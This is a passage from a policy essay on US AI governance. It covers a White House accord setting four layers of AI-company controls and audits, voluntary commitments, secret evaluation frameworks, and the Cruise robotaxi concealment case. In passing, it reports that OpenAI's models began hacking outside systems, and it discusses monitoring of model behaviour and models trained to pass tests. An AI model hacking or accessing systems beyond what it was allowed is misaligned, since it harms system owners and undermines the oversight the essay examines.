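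Federal policy could override the law. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that an order of December 2025 was meant to protect innovation from costly and inconsistent state rules. The administration has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, though AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as not enacted. One national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty state rules, but whether it would be as strict depends on what Congress put in place of the state laws.

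### The White House accord

On the day that Huang made his remark, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The document, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fills about a page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its wording, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

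1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with real authority checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
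4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. The four layers include no deadlines or penalties, and don't require companies to publish their auditors' findings. Each company chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

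The accord says the layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also stressed the need for public confidence. By O'Neill's standard, public confidence is the wrong test. People who can't see an auditor's findings can't tell whether a company has working controls or just four committees with suitable names.

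Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, which critics see as the problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) that voluntary promises were only meant to be temporary, and that treating them as permanent could lead to a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability.

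Sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to President Biden's White House in 2023 and 2024, covering matters such as testing and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good security, but outsiders couldn't tell because the companies hadn't described it.

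Defenders of the accord can reply that it took effect at once, while Congress had passed nothing comparable, and that it can change as models do. David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety, and Amodei called the accord "a start", according to Basu. A public promise may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Karpf cites the agency's former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

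The case for enforcement is strongest where a promise conflicts with a company's plans. Basu also cites a New York Times article, published on the day of the signing, which said that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer asks companies to give authority to staff who raise such warnings, but the accord provides no way to check whether they have it.

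On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). METR's team started work at Anthropic that month. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented this as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it plausibly does. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to embed evaluators with the access of employees. Within two months of signing the accord, OpenAI could therefore point to it, a weaker promise than Altman's, as the one it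 was keeping.

A separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models is even less open. It rests on an executive order of 2 June, and leading companies met the government about it in August. The framework is voluntary, and the administration has kept its text private, which has annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish it, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Small companies can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen, so secrecy is harder to justify for the rules than for the details of a test. Keeping those details private may be sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass the test. In December, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake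 to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) called for decisive action from Congress as well as the states.

### Whether candour would have saved Cruise

Cruise is the usual example of a company that lost its business by hiding a failure. On 2 October 2023, another driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

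By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day staff met city, state and federal officials and played them a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that internet trouble had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. It found no proof that staff meant to mislead the officials, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal regulator, NHTSA.

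California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned what had happened from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid fines of $112,500 to a state commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

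The fines came to about $2.1 million, so losing permission to operate was the heavier punishment. Concealment almost certainly made that loss worse, since the state gave it as one of its reasons. It also left officials unsure what else they had not been told. Waymo, by contrast, reported its collision with a child in Santa Monica and kept its cars on the road while NHTSA investigated.

Candour might not have saved the company. The state also considered the cars unsafe, and had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023 after one collided with a fire engine. Waymo's collision was much less serious than Cruise's, and General Motors also had commercial reasons for stopping. Uber's experience suggests that honesty isn't always enough to keep a self-driving programme going. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit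 in December 2020, though no regulator had found that it concealed the crash.

Cruise's case supports the narrower conclusion that hiding a failure is a bad bet when the truth is likely to come out. Suppose disclosing an accident would cost a company $100 million in delays, and getting caught hiding it would cost $1 billion. Hiding it then saves money, on average, if the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. Cruise's chance of getting caught was high because the crash happened on a city street, the victim went to hospital, and federal officials could demand the full video.

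When an AI company's model misbehaves on the company's own computers, outsiders are much less likely to find out, because the only record may be in logs the company controls. In such cases, candour will protect innovation only if someone outside the company can see those logs, or if an employee who has seen them can safely speak up.
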